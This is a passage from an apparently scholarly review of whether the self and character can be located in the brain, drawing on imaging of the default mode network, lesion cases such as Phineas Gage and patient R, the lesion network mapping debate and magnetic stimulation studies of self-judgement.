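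Personal relevance could also explain the Chinese result. In Abraham's experiments, which did not compare cultures, people close to the participant produced a stronger response than celebrities did. If the Chinese participants saw their mothers more often, worried about them more or had more recent memories of them, the same mechanism would produce a larger response. The groups would then differ in their relationships, but not necessarily in what they count as the self. Bower and Gilligan's finding that a mother can be as good a memory aid as oneself can also be explained without a theory of culture.

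Comparing groups also brings back the need for larger samples. To test whether mothers are closer to the self in one culture, researchers can subtract each person's response to a stranger from the response to the mother, and compare the average of this difference between the groups. People no longer serve as their own control for culture. With n people in each group, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about

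2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. For 20 people per group this is 0.89, a very large difference by the standards of psychology. Detecting a gap of 0.5 takes about 63 people per group.

Even a large study would show only that two groups differ, and people from different countries also differ in language, education, wealth and much else. A stronger test would measure how interdependent each participant's self-image is and check whether this predicts the brain response within each country as well as between countries. It would also compare patterns of brain activity instead of relying on its strength, and use the same scanner and equally close relationships in both groups.

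### Locating a judgement and locating a character

The students in the 2023 experiments judged whether they were compassionate and talkative, but also whether they were tall, had hay fever or came from Tokyo. When a student confirms that she is tall, her medial prefrontal cortex may well be active, but her height is not a property of that brain region. Her compassion does depend on her brain, but a scan taken while she judges it may still not show the trait itself.

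The timing of the activity supports the same conclusion. The patterns that reflected importance appeared only while the students were judging themselves, not when they saw the same words with a question about nouns or a friend. A compassionate person doesn't stop being compassionate while she sorts nouns from verbs. If her compassion has a realizer, it has to last through such tasks, perhaps as connections between cells that a scanner can't detect. Potvin and colleagues similarly distinguish the self as the subject of experience from the self as an object of knowledge. They explain that imaging studies have mostly examined the second because it is hard to design a task that isolates the first.

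Still, a person's self-image is related to their character. Levorsen and colleagues give the example of a woman who considers being a mother important and is likely to be more attentive and consistent in that role than in others. What people consider central to their identity also overlaps with their values, which are part of character. The patterns for importance may therefore reflect character more closely than a record of which adjectives fit. To test this, researchers would have to compare the patterns with what people do outside the scanner, for instance whether students with a strong response to "family-oriented" go home more often than others who describe themselves in the same way.

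## The default mode network: for the self, or for inward thought in general

The midline regions that respond when people judge themselves are also active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. These regions are part of the default mode network. Parts of this network also respond when people remember a holiday, imagine a street or work out what someone else believes, although some researchers have treated it as the brain's network for the self.

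### How researchers found the network

In the 1990s, Shulman and colleagues found that several brain regions were more active when people rested quietly with their eyes closed than when they worked on a task (recounted in Moran, Kelley and Heatherton, 2013, *What Can the Organization of the Brain's Default Mode Network Tell us About Self-Knowledge?*). This was surprising because imaging studies often use rest as a baseline, and one would expect a task to add activity to it. The regions include the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex on the midline, and parts of the temporal and parietal lobes on the sides of the brain.

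These regions could be more active at rest because rest increases their activity or because tasks reduce it. Researchers tested this by measuring what share of the oxygen in the blood each region uses. This share falls when a region becomes more active. In resting people it was nearly the same throughout the brain, so the regions were at their ordinary baseline during rest, and tasks reduced their activity. This finding led in 2001 to the idea of a "default mode" of brain function, which continues while people rest and is suspended when they turn their attention to the outside world.

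Later studies also found functional connectivity between these regions, which is the reason for calling them a network.

### Why it became a "self network"

Around the same time, other experiments linked the midline regions to self-judgement. Several laboratories then compared the two sets of results and found that rest and self-judgement involve many of the same regions. People with nothing to do often think about themselves, so a natural guess was that the network exists for thinking about oneself.

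However, the network does not respond to everything that concerns the self. Molnar-Szakacs and Uddin (2013), in *Self-Processing and the Default Mode Network*, note that it responds more consistently when people reflect on their own personality than when they recognize themselves physically. In one of their experiments, participants saw pictures that blended their own face with the face of someone they knew. Certain right frontal and parietal areas were more active when a picture contained more of the participant's own face. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and other parts of the default mode network fell when participants saw themselves, but not when they saw the other person. The researchers suggest that a familiar face prompts social thoughts, which offset the usual drop in activity during a task.

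Moran and colleagues offer three explanations for the midline's role in self-judgement, which they describe as speculative and overlapping. Each treats self-judgement as a special case of something more general. The midline may handle information about people, with the self as the most familiar person. The medial prefrontal cortex may combine information from the senses with information from within, or it may help determine what a person thinks about next.

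### The rival accounts

Researchers have proposed at least five functions for the network, and each implies a different test:

- If the network is for self-reference, it should respond more when people judge themselves than when they judge someone else.
- If it builds mental scenes, it should respond when people remember an event, imagine one or picture a route, even if their own character is irrelevant.
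- If it is for understanding other minds, it should respond when people work out what someone believes or wants.
- If it handles meaning and narrative, it should respond to general knowledge and to the way a story develops.
- If it keeps track of the current situation, it should respond when people drop one task for a very different one.

These functions overlap in everyday thought. Remembering a quarrel with your sister involves thinking about yourself, a place, her feelings and a story. An experiment therefore needs tasks that separate the functions as far as possible.

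Jessica Andrews-Hanna and her colleagues proposed in 2010 that different parts of the network do different jobs. In their scheme, a dorsal medial subsystem helps people think about mental states. It includes the upper medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of each side of the brain. A medial temporal subsystem, which includes the hippocampus and nearby areas, builds scenes from memory. Both connect to a midline core that deals with personally significant information. This core consists of the anterior medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex.

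*The Functional Convergence and Heterogeneity of Social, Episodic, and Self-Referential Thought* (Wen, Mitchell and Duncan, 2020) tested this scheme by giving 27 people six tasks in the same scanner. The table shows which subsystems responded, based on the average across the regions in each.

| Task | Compared with | Subsystems that responded |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what a character in a story believes | Judging other facts in a story | Dorsal medial, core |
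| Personal moral dilemmas | Dilemmas with no moral content | Dorsal medial, core |
| Filling gaps in a text about one's own past | Filling gaps in a text of general knowledge | All three, least in dorsal medial |
| Picturing landmarks in Cambridge | Picturing the segments of digital numbers | All three, least in dorsal medial |
| Judging whether adjectives describe oneself | Judging whether they describe the Queen | Core most, also dorsal medial |
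| Resting | Remembering the positions of coloured squares | Core and dorsal medial, weakly |

The landmark task is especially hard for the self-reference account to explain. Participants imagined, for example, standing at the Botanic Garden facing King's College, and decided whether a park called Parker's Piece would be on their left or right. They had to imagine where they were standing, which a defender of the account could say involves the self, but having a viewpoint is very different from knowing whether one is patient or generous.

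Difficulty may explain part of the results for memories and landmarks. Participants took 3.0 seconds on average to answer the questions about digital numbers and 2.3 seconds for those about landmarks, and they rated the texts about their own past as easier than the others. Demanding tasks reduce the network's activity, so the harder comparison tasks could have made the memory and landmark tasks seem to activate it more than they did. But difficulty does not easily explain why the memory and landmark tasks had their strongest effects in different places from the social tasks.

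No region responded significantly in all six comparisons, though several, including the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, did so in five. Self-judgement strongly activated one half of the supposed core, the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, but only weakly activated the other, the posterior cingulate. So if any part of the network has a special connection with self-judgement, it is probably the medial prefrontal part.

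In many regions the fine pattern of activity for self-judgement also differed from the patterns for the other tasks. This gives the self-reference account some support, but the comparison with judging the Queen may exaggerate how much self-judgement differs from the other tasks, because it subtracts much of what judging oneself shares with judging other people. Levorsen and colleagues used an impersonal comparison task and found a large overlap between self-judgement and other inward-looking tasks.

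Wen and colleagues favour the view that the network represents the broad context of what a person is thinking about, such as who is involved, where it happens and how it relates to the self. Different parts of the network supply different elements, and the network combines them. This view fits their results well, but it is flexible enough to fit many other results too. None of their six comparisons tested how people follow a story or switch between tasks.

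*A network-level test of the role of the co-activated default mode network in episodic recall and social cognition* identified sets of regions that are active together and tested which sets respond to a task as a whole. Knowledge about people depended on the same network as knowledge about other things, and the default mode network was not involved. Thinking about other minds was associated with a separate frontoparietal network. However, that network included the temporoparietal and upper medial prefrontal areas that Andrews-Hanna's scheme assigns to the default mode network, so the disagreement is partly about which regions count as part of the default mode network.

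### Two networks in each person

Most of these studies average over many people, which blurs fine detail because no two brains are laid out identically. To avoid this, Braga and Buckner (2017), in *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity*, scanned just four people, 24 times each, and analysed each brain separately.

In half of each person's scans, they chose two neighbouring points in the left prefrontal cortex and mapped the regions whose signals rose and fell with the signal at each point. The two maps looked similar but hardly overlapped. Both networks had regions in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes and along the midline, and these regions lay side by side in at least eight parts of the cortex. Only network A was connected to the parahippocampal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus that is important for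 memory and for processing places.

Braga and Buckner then tested the division on the other half of the scans. They ran 20 tests, covering five parts of the brain in each of the four people, and all 20 supported it. A later study, *Parallel distributed networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition of distinct regions*, found both networks in all five participants.

The two networks also tend to serve different functions. *Parallel distributed networks dissociate episodic and social functions within the individual* (2020) reports three experiments, each with six people scanned four times. Network A responded more when people remembered their past or imagined their future, and network B responded more when they thought about other people's mental states. The difference appeared in every part of the cortex examined, including the midline areas that earlier studies described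 as shared hubs. Some of what looked like a common core in averaged scans may therefore be two networks too close together to tell apart.

Remembering one's past involves many processes, and it was unclear which of them activates network A. To find out, DiNicola, Ariyo and Buckner (2022), in *Functional specialization of parallel distributed networks revealed by analysis of trial-to-trial variation*, used 180 questions about people's lives and general knowledge that ten people had answered in the scanner. Separate groups of 136 and 238 people answered subsets of these questions online and rated their thinking on 16 scales, such as how much they had pictured a scene, thought about other people's feelings or relied on their own past. The researchers combined related ratings into broader scores and tested which scores predicted how each network's response varied from question to question.

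Network A was more active the more a question led people to picture a scene and where things were in it. The correlation was 0.61, compared with −0.07 for network B. Even among questions that did not require people to remember their own past or imagine their future, scene-building correlated with network A's activity at 0.48. Adjusting for difficulty lowered the main correlation only to 0.59, so difficulty does not explain the link. Network B's activity was associated with thinking about other people, but more weakly.

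The study is less informative about the self. The scores for personal relevance and reliance on one's own past were closely related to difficulty, so the researchers could not clearly separate their effects. The results show that building scenes can explain much of network A's activity without self-judgement, but they don't rule out a further contribution from the self, particularly in the medial prefrontal cortex.

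### Anatomy and the flow of signals

The network's anatomy also suggests a broad role. *The architecture of the human default mode network explored through cytoarchitecture, wiring and signal flow* (Paquola, Garber and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed reconstruction of one postmortem brain to examine how the network's cells are arranged in layers. The study combined this with scans of living people to estimate how the network communicates with the rest of the cortex.

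The default mode network contains five of the six main types of cortex, from areas that process sensory information to areas associated with memory and emotion. Some of its regions, such as the precuneus at the back of the midline, receive many signals from outside the network, while others, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, receive relatively few. The network sends output about equally strongly to every type of cortex, unlike any other network the researchers examined.

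Paquola and colleagues suggest that the network can combine information from many sources and shift between thought about the surroundings and thought detached from them. This favours a general role in inward and outward thought over a special role for the self. The relatively isolated medial prefrontal areas might suit self-reflection, but they would suit daydreaming about a stranger equally well. The team estimated the direction of the signals using a statistical model of resting scans. When they repeated the analysis in eight living people, the main differences in tissue structure reappeared, but the relation between structure and incoming signals was weaker and no longer significant (p = 0.10).

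### Reverse inference

Concluding that someone is thinking about themselves because their default mode network is active, if thinking about oneself activates that network, is an example of reverse inference. It is unreliable when many kinds of thought activate the same regions.

Suppose that a woman thinks about herself in 20 of 100 moments, and that the network is active in 16 of these. In the other 80 moments she thinks about places, plans and friends, and the network is active in 32. The probability that she is thinking about herself when the network is active is then

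16 ÷ (16 + 32) = 1/3

So when the network was active, she would usually be thinking about something else. If it were active in only 4 of the other 80 moments, the probability that she was thinking about herself would rise to 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. A reverse inference is therefore stronger when other thoughts rarely produce the same activity, and when thoughts about the self are common to begin with.

Vessel, Starr and Rubin (2013) provide a good example of the problem in *Art reaches within*. They showed 16 people 109 unfamiliar artworks and asked them to rate from 1 to 4 how much each one moved them. The medial prefrontal cortex was less active than at rest for works rated 1, 2 or 3, but about as active as at rest for works rated 4. The participants disagreed widely about which works were moving, so the difference can't be due to features of particular works. Vessel and colleagues suggest that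 a moving work fits the viewer so well that it reaches brain systems related to the self.

This is possible, but a moving painting might also make viewers remember a place, imagine a scene or wonder what the artist felt. To support the first explanation, the researchers could have asked participants what they were thinking about and checked whether thoughts about themselves predicted the activity better than memories or scenes did.

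The original argument for a self network has the same weakness. The network's activity at rest does not show that resting people are thinking about themselves, because they may also be remembering, planning or thinking about someone else.

### Could the network realize the self?

The default mode network as a whole is a poor candidate for the part of the brain that realizes the self. Much of its activity involves thinking about scenes and other people, so it fails the test of separability. The medial prefrontal cortex is a better candidate, but only for self-representation, and it also responds to many other kinds of thought.

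The dense scans are good evidence that each person's two networks are stable, since their layout stayed much the same across the two halves of the scans. They are also some evidence that different people have the same networks, since everyone in these small studies had both. But a similar layout can't explain why one person thinks of herself as shy and another as bold.

The networks' exact positions also differ from person to person, so the same spot on a standard map may belong to network A in one person and network B in another. Brain-wide association studies, which compare the same location in everyone, may therefore be comparing different networks. Mapping each person's networks first would reduce the problem, though it takes much more scanning time.

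None of these experiments changed the network to see whether people's self-knowledge changed with it. Psychedelic drugs alter its activity, but they affect many other parts of the brain too. Studying people with damage confined to the medial prefrontal cortex would be a more specific test. If they could still describe their own character accurately, the region could not be necessary for self-knowledge, however strongly it responds in a scanner.

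## Patients whose character changed or whose self-knowledge survived

Doctors have been describing the effects of brain injuries and diseases on character for more than 150 years.

### Phineas Gage

The best-known patient is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his head and destroyed much of his left frontal lobe, but he lived for almost 12 more years. His doctor, John Harlow, published the main account of the psychological effects in 1868. He wrote that Gage's mind had changed so much that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". In popular versions of the story, a reliable foreman becomes a drifter or a psychopath.

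The records support much less than this. The historian Macmillan (2008) writes in *Phineas Gage* that researchers have learned little about the case since 1868, and that much of the writing about it is wrong. Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena traced Gage to Chile, where he drove a horse-drawn coach. The job required him to turn up on time, control the horses and deal with passengers, so he had presumably regained a good deal of self-control by then. According to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage*, most of 23 recent psychology textbooks give a distorted or incomplete account.

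Harlow's report is still reasonable evidence that Gage changed for a time, but poor evidence about which part of the brain was responsible. Nobody examined Gage's brain after his death, so researchers have had to reconstruct the damage from his skull. One team, whose work the British Psychological Society describes in another article, stresses that the rod also damaged white-matter fibres. Cutting these fibres can disrupt regions far from the wound.

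### Larger groups of patients

Later researchers studied many patients whose brain damage had been located, and asked relatives about them in a standard way. *Acquired Personality Disturbances Associated With Bilateral Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Region* (Barrash, Tranel and Anderson, 2000) compared seven patients who had damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, with 50 who had damage elsewhere. All seven developed a similar pattern. Their emotions were generally dulled but poorly controlled, they made bad decisions, especially about other people, and they had little insight into how they had changed. Some researchers call this pattern "acquired sociopathy", although others have since reported it after damage outside this region.

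Barrash, Bruss and colleagues (2021), in *Lesions in different prefrontal sectors are associated with different types of acquired personality disturbances*, studied 182 adults with a lesion (an area of brain damage) that had been stable for months or years. Most had had a stroke, a benign tumour or surgery for epilepsy. A spouse or other relative rated each patient on 30 characteristics, both as the patient had been before the damage and as they were now. Brain damage should not affect four of the 30, which helped the researchers spot unreliable ratings.

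The researchers, who had registered their predictions, then divided the prefrontal cortex into three areas and tested whether the share of each area a patient had lost predicted the kind of change. In a separate analysis, they searched for associations without choosing areas in advance.

| Kind of change | Typical signs | Prefrontal areas linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and social | Irritability, impatience, insensitivity | Ventromedial, in both analyses |
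| Loss of feeling and drive | Blunted emotions, apathy, social withdrawal | Dorsomedial (upper medial), in only one analysis |
| Poor planning and persistence | Lack of initiative, repeating the same behaviour | Dorsolateral and ventromedial |
| Distress | Anxiety, depression, being easily overwhelmed | None |

This is better causal evidence than a correlation between a trait and cortical thickness, because a patient's irritability could not have caused the tumour. The two kinds of evidence also differ in one case. Owens and colleagues had linked neuroticism to a thicker dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but patients who lost part of that area did not become reliably more or less distressed, and distress is the change that most resembles neuroticism.

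However, the study measured only problems. The researchers treated everything from average to exemplary behaviour as normal, so someone who went from average to exceptional patience counted as unchanged. Most patients also show two or more kinds of change at once. Relatives described the patient's earlier character from memory, sometimes years later, and the contrast with the present may have made the past look better than it was.

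Less selective samples confirm that the front of the brain matters but provide little evidence about what each part does. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* covers 1,027 people with head injuries. Psychiatrists diagnosed a personality disorder in 52.7% of those with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, compared with 11.0% of the others. Because these were forensic assessments, some people may have had a financial reason to exaggerate.

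The review *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* found poor evidence that particular lesions lead to particular changes. In the published case studies, the frontal lobes were damaged in 8 of 11 patients who became irritable, 6 of 10 whose mood changed and all 5 who became apathetic. Knowing that someone has frontal damage therefore does little to help predict how they will change.

### When a disease changes someone's values

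Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that kill nerve cells in the frontal and temporal lobes, often before age 65. In the behavioural variant, the early symptoms are mostly changes in behaviour, while memory may be fairly good. People can become tactless or apathetic, lose interest in how others feel, repeat pointless routines or develop a craving for sweets.

Miller and colleagues (2001), in *Neuroanatomy of the self*, reviewed the records of 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia, looking for dramatic changes in the self, such as new political or religious views or a new way of dressing. They found such changes in six of the seven patients whose disease mainly affected the right frontal lobe, but in only one of the other 65.

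This striking difference rests on seven people and on what their doctors happened to write down. Damage on the left often impairs language, so some patients with left-sided disease may have had new opinions that they couldn't express. The disease also spreads, and by the time a family notices a religious conversion, it may have reached well beyond the area that looks worst on a scan. In DeYoung's theory, political and religious views are learned adaptations rather than traits, so losing them would not show that the right frontal lobe sets a person's traits.

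Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked which changes make a patient seem like a different person. They surveyed 248 family members of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Relatives reported the greatest change in identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly destroys the control of movement. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, were the main predictor of perceived identity change. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for the other symptoms.

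The relatives were judging someone else's identity, so their answers show how people think of a patient's character but can't be used to locate it in the brain. They still give a reason to separate character from memory, since a man with Alzheimer's disease may forget his wedding and still seem like the same person to his wife.

### R, who kept an outdated picture of himself

If self-knowledge depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, someone who has lost that region should have trouble describing themselves. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues tested this in a man they call R (*Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, 2012).

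In 1980 a virus infected R's brain and destroyed about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex. His right medial prefrontal cortex was gone, and what remained of the left looked highly abnormal. He also lost the hippocampus on both sides and could form almost no new memories of events. His intelligence was normal, and people who met him for the first time usually noticed nothing wrong.

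R was 57 when the researchers gave him a long series of tests. In one, an experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on his nose, and R wiped it off when he later saw himself in a mirror. On two days, he picked himself out of photographs without a mistake, although many were taken after his illness. He recognized only half of the same pictures when the researchers cropped them to show just the face. Like most people, he found it more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. When asked what it was like to be him, he said he was a "normal person with a bad memory".

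He also completed a Big Five questionnaire twice, a year apart. His answers were about as consistent as those of healthy people, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.71. But R described himself as introverted, while his mother and sister rated him as more extraverted. The researchers, who had worked with him for two decades, shared the family's impression. His family said he had been reserved before the illness and had become outgoing since, so he seemed to be describing his earlier personality.

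R's case is therefore good evidence that someone can have a stable picture of their own character with little or no working medial prefrontal cortex. But his picture was out of date, so the case doesn't rule out a role for the region in self-knowledge. Philippi and colleagues attribute the outdated picture to his amnesia, which would have kept him from learning about his new behaviour. The case also doesn't test the back of the midline, because his posterior cingulate cortex was largely intact.

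Other amnesic patients make this explanation less certain. The psychologist Endel Tulving described one of them, K.C., in 1993. A motorcycle accident had changed K.C.'s personality and left him unable to remember a single event from his life. Yet his ratings of his own traits agreed with his mother's description of his current personality, not his earlier one. He had learned about his new character without being able to recall anything he had done. Amnesia for events evidently does not always prevent people from updating their self-image, so R's prefrontal damage may have contributed to his mistake. Alternatively, K.C. may have kept more of his ability to learn facts than R did.

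Stanley Klein and his colleagues described another such patient, D.B., who lost his memory for events after his heart stopped. He rated his own traits consistently, and his ratings agreed with his daughter's ratings of him. However, his description of his daughter's character did not match her view of herself.

The cases of D.B. and K.C. are relevant to whether self-judgement is special. Neither man could recall the past occasions that critics say people use to work out their own traits, so both must have had a summary of their traits stored in some other form. D.B.'s difficulty judging his daughter's traits suggests that this summary can survive when knowledge of a close relative does not. The summary need not have its own place in the brain to survive, because people probably think about their own character more often than anyone else's.

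Patients can also misjudge themselves without any amnesia of this kind. *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders* describes research on 67 people with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia that linked shrinkage of the medial prefrontal cortex to poor awareness of their difficulties with everyday tasks. But knowing that you can no longer manage your bills is different from knowing that you are an introvert, and a patient can be aware of one impairment but not another. R knew that his memory was bad but insisted that he could smell, even after failing to notice a lemon under his nose.

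### Lesion network mapping

If lesions in quite different places can produce the same symptom, as they seem to for changes of character, perhaps they all disrupt one circuit. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced a method for finding it, called lesion network mapping. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* used it on 61 lesions in roughly these steps:

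1. Draw the outline of each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. In scans of 1,000 healthy people, measure the functional connectivity between that location and every other part of the brain.
3. Keep only the strong connections.
4. For each part of the brain, count how many of the lesions connect to it.

The parts with the highest counts are supposed to form the circuit behind the symptom. Scans of healthy people replace the patients' own, because hardly anyone has a brain scan before an unexpected injury.

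In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues argued that lesion network mapping produces nearly the same map for every condition. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that he first noticed the similarity between maps for psychosis, addiction and depression, and later found the same regions in studies of migraine and vertigo. When his team tested the method on imaginary lesions in random places, they got essentially the same map. More than 200 published studies have used the method.

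Suppose that a hub, meaning a very well-connected region, has strong connections to 80% of possible lesion sites, and a quieter region has them to 20%. Of 60 lesions scattered at random, about 48 will connect to the hub and 12 to the quiet region. If researchers keep every region that connects to at least 75% of the lesions, which here means 45, the hub will appear on the map whatever the symptom is. If 27 lesions connect to the quiet region, more than twice the number expected by chance, the map will still omit that region.

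Defenders of the method replied that careful users already deal with this by comparing the lesions for one symptom with lesions for others. Askham (2026) reports in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps did differ between conditions. Van den Heuvel doubts that further tests can fix a method that derives all its networks from a single set of connections. Fox concedes that he and his colleagues never published clear instructions for the tests.

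In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed cut-off with a comparison against chance. They moved each lesion to a random place in the brain 10,000 times, keeping its size and shape. A region counted only if it connected to more of the real lesions than of the relocated ones. As expected, the corrected map showed the visual cortex for loss of vision and included the hippocampus for amnesia. No region passed this test for migraine, or for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions. The migraine data covered only 11 sites, so the test could have missed a real network.

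This is encouraging for the method, but none of the ten conditions was a change of personality. The closest was anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own paralysis or blindness. For both forms, the researchers found a shared area on the midline that others have linked to awareness of one's body. Published circuits for aggression and similar traits deserve caution until someone applies a similar test to lesions that change character. Researchers have also had an older dispute over whether the method can predict symptoms at all. Cohen, Ferguson and Fox (2021) defended it in *Lesion network mapping predicts post-stroke behavioural deficits and improves localization* against a study of stroke patients in which it had performed badly.

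### From damage to location

Even a perfect map of the lesions that change character might not show where character is realized. A kind woman who can no longer plan ahead may stop sending birthday cards, and her friends may think she has stopped caring. In Parkinson's disease the facial muscles often stiffen, which can make a warm person look cold. In both cases the damaged part is necessary for expressing the trait but need not realize it. Barrash and colleagues' category of poor planning and persistence seems especially open to this interpretation, because relatives can only rate what they see.

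Researchers can partly check whether a trait survived brain damage by testing it in several ways. If a woman who has trouble planning still worries about her friends, and is generous when someone else makes the arrangements, her kindness has probably survived. If she no longer cares in any setting, the damage has affected more than planning, though it may have removed a cause of her kindness rather than the neural processes that realize it.

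An ability that survives damage to a brain region may still depend on that region in healthy people. R had lived with his damage for about thirty years, long enough for other parts of his brain to take over some of the lost functions. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different mechanisms can produce the same function. A healthy person might use the medial prefrontal cortex for self-judgement while R uses something else. Karnath (2020) recommends studying stroke patients soon after the stroke, before the brain has had time to reorganize. Magnetic stimulation leaves even less time for reorganization because it disrupts a region only briefly. In a language model, researchers can remove a component and test the rest immediately.

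Patients are nevertheless a useful check on scans. Glascher and colleagues (2012) give the example of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" while ignoring its meaning. The anterior cingulate cortex is active during the test, but patients with damage there do it as well as anyone, so a region can evidently be active in a task without being needed for it.

A single patient who loses one ability and keeps another may not show that the two depend on different mechanisms, because the lost ability may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation. For example, one patient might become irritable but still plan well, while another, with damage elsewhere, plans badly but stays even-tempered. The overall severity of the damage can't explain both patterns, so irritability and planning must depend on at least partly different mechanisms.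 Barrash and colleagues' results don't show a double dissociation, since ventromedial damage was associated with both kinds of change. Glascher and colleagues came closer with a larger sample of 344 patients. According to Bownds (2012), they found one prefrontal network for cognitive control and another for decisions about value, but they measured test performance rather than character.

R provides half of a double dissociation between traits and self-knowledge, because his character changed but his description of it did not. The other half would be a patient whose relatives see no change in her character but who now describes herself wrongly, though she can still use the questionnaire properly to describe other people. Together, the two cases would be strong evidence that having a trait and knowing about it depend on at least partly separate processes in the brain.

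Such patients would not prove that either character or self-knowledge has its own place in the brain. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a simulated neural network that had learned to read. Depending on where he damaged it, the network became worse at reading either concrete or abstract words, although no part of it was devoted to either kind.

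## Interventions in healthy volunteers: magnetic stimulation and psychedelics

Researchers test most patients months or years after the brain damage occurred, and few patients have a reliable record of what they were like before it. Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid both problems. Researchers can disturb a person's brain for a fraction of a second with a magnetic pulse, or for several hours with a drug, and compare the same person with and without the disturbance.

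### How magnetic stimulation works

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a researcher holds a coil against someone's head and sends a short, strong burst of electricity through the coil. This creates a magnetic field that passes through the skull and causes electric currents in the cortex underneath. Nerve cells fire when they otherwise wouldn't, which briefly disrupts the region's work. Researchers can vary the delay between a question and the pulse to find out whether and when the region is needed to answer.

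Bao, Howidi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Referential Processing Effects of Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, reviewed 27 experiments that combined magnetic or electrical stimulation with tasks about oneself. Repeated magnetic pulses can have effects that outlast the stimulation. Generally, one pulse per second or fewer makes the cortex less excitable, and five or more per second make it more excitable. But a less excitable region doesn't always mean worse performance, so it is hard to predict how stimulation will affect someone's judgements.

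The midline regions that respond to self-judgement are hard to reach with magnetic stimulation. The magnetic field weakens quickly with distance from the coil, and the posterior cingulate cortex lies several centimetres below the scalp. *Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS* (Bellaali, Sulcova and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary coils usually can't reach this region. A stronger pulse reaches deeper tissue but also has a greater effect on everything above it.

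A pulse also makes a loud click and taps the scalp, which could distract people and slow their answers. To control for this, researchers use sham stimulation, for example with the coil turned on its side, or they stimulate a different part of the head.

### Disturbing the memory of a self-judgement

In the best-known experiment on self-judgement (Lou, Luber and colleagues, 2004, *Parietal Cortex and Representation of the Mental Self*), participants rated how well traits described themselves, their best friend and the Queen of Denmark. They then had to give the same answers again as fast as they could, while the researchers delivered single magnetic pulses over the front, the upper back or the very back of the head, up to 480 milliseconds after the trait word appeared. The researchers based the pulse strength on the strength needed to move the feet, a sensible choice because the brain area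 that controls the feet also lies deep in the midline.

A magnetic pulse over the medial parietal cortex (towards the back of the midline) 160 milliseconds after the word made people less efficient at retrieving judgements of themselves than judgements of others. Pulses over the medial prefrontal cortex had no detectable effect.

Bao and colleagues list 25 participants for the magnetic stimulation experiment. It had no sham condition, so the other two sites served as controls. By the power formula used earlier for scanning tasks, a single comparison within 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers tried several delays at three sites, which made a false positive more likely.

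In a follow-up with 15 people, researchers stimulated the medial prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal lobule, an area towards the back of each side of the brain. Pulses over either lobule reduced the difference between judging oneself and judging a friend, and the effect was much stronger on the left. Medial prefrontal stimulation again had no detectable effect. The lobule results support a role for the parietal cortex in general, but they don't replicate the medial parietal result because the follow-up didn't include stimulation of that site.

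The lack of a frontal effect is surprising because scans consistently link the medial prefrontal cortex to self-judgement. The pulses may not have reached the relevant part of this region, or the region may help people form a judgement of themselves but not repeat one they have already made. Lou and colleagues disturbed the retrieval of a self-description, but they did not show that a pulse could make a patient person impatient or make her think she was.

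### Recognizing one's own face

Recognizing oneself in a picture depends on different information from knowing that one is shy. Uddin and colleagues (2006) tested self-recognition in eight people, who watched pictures of their own face gradually change into a familiar one and pressed a button when the identity seemed to change. After 20 minutes of magnetic stimulation over the right inferior parietal lobule, at one pulse per second, participants were more inclined to judge the blended faces as their own. Stimulating the left side had no detectable effect. The experiment had no sham condition, and with so few participants it could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation.

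Heinisch and colleagues also found the main result in two studies of ten people each, both with sham stimulation. In the second study, the same stimulation did not affect how people distinguished between two other faces, so it probably didn't disturb face recognition in general.

*Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of right temporoparietal area inhibits self-recognition* reports the opposite effect with a weak electric current that researchers expected to make the area more excitable. Participants needed to see more of their own face before they recognized it. Sham stimulation and a current in the other direction did not have this effect. Bao and colleagues report that the experiment had 60 participants, divided between the conditions.

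These results are easy to overstate, because a person's threshold for accepting a picture as herself can shift without her getting worse at telling her face from another's. Suppose a woman normally accepts a picture as herself if it contains at least 50% of her face, and stimulation lowers this threshold to 45%. She will now call more pictures "me", but she may be just as good at telling which of two pictures contains more of her face. *The role of prefrontal cortex and temporoparietal junction in interpersonal comfort* nevertheless describes Uddin's result as a disturbance in the ability to tell one's own face from another's.

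### Attempts to change self-evaluation

Other experiments tested whether the medial prefrontal cortex makes people judge themselves too kindly. Most people assign more good traits and fewer bad ones to themselves than to a friend, a tendency psychologists call self-enhancement. The table shows four magnetic stimulation experiments from Bao and colleagues' review and one electrical stimulation experiment from Mainz, Britz and colleagues' *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (2020).

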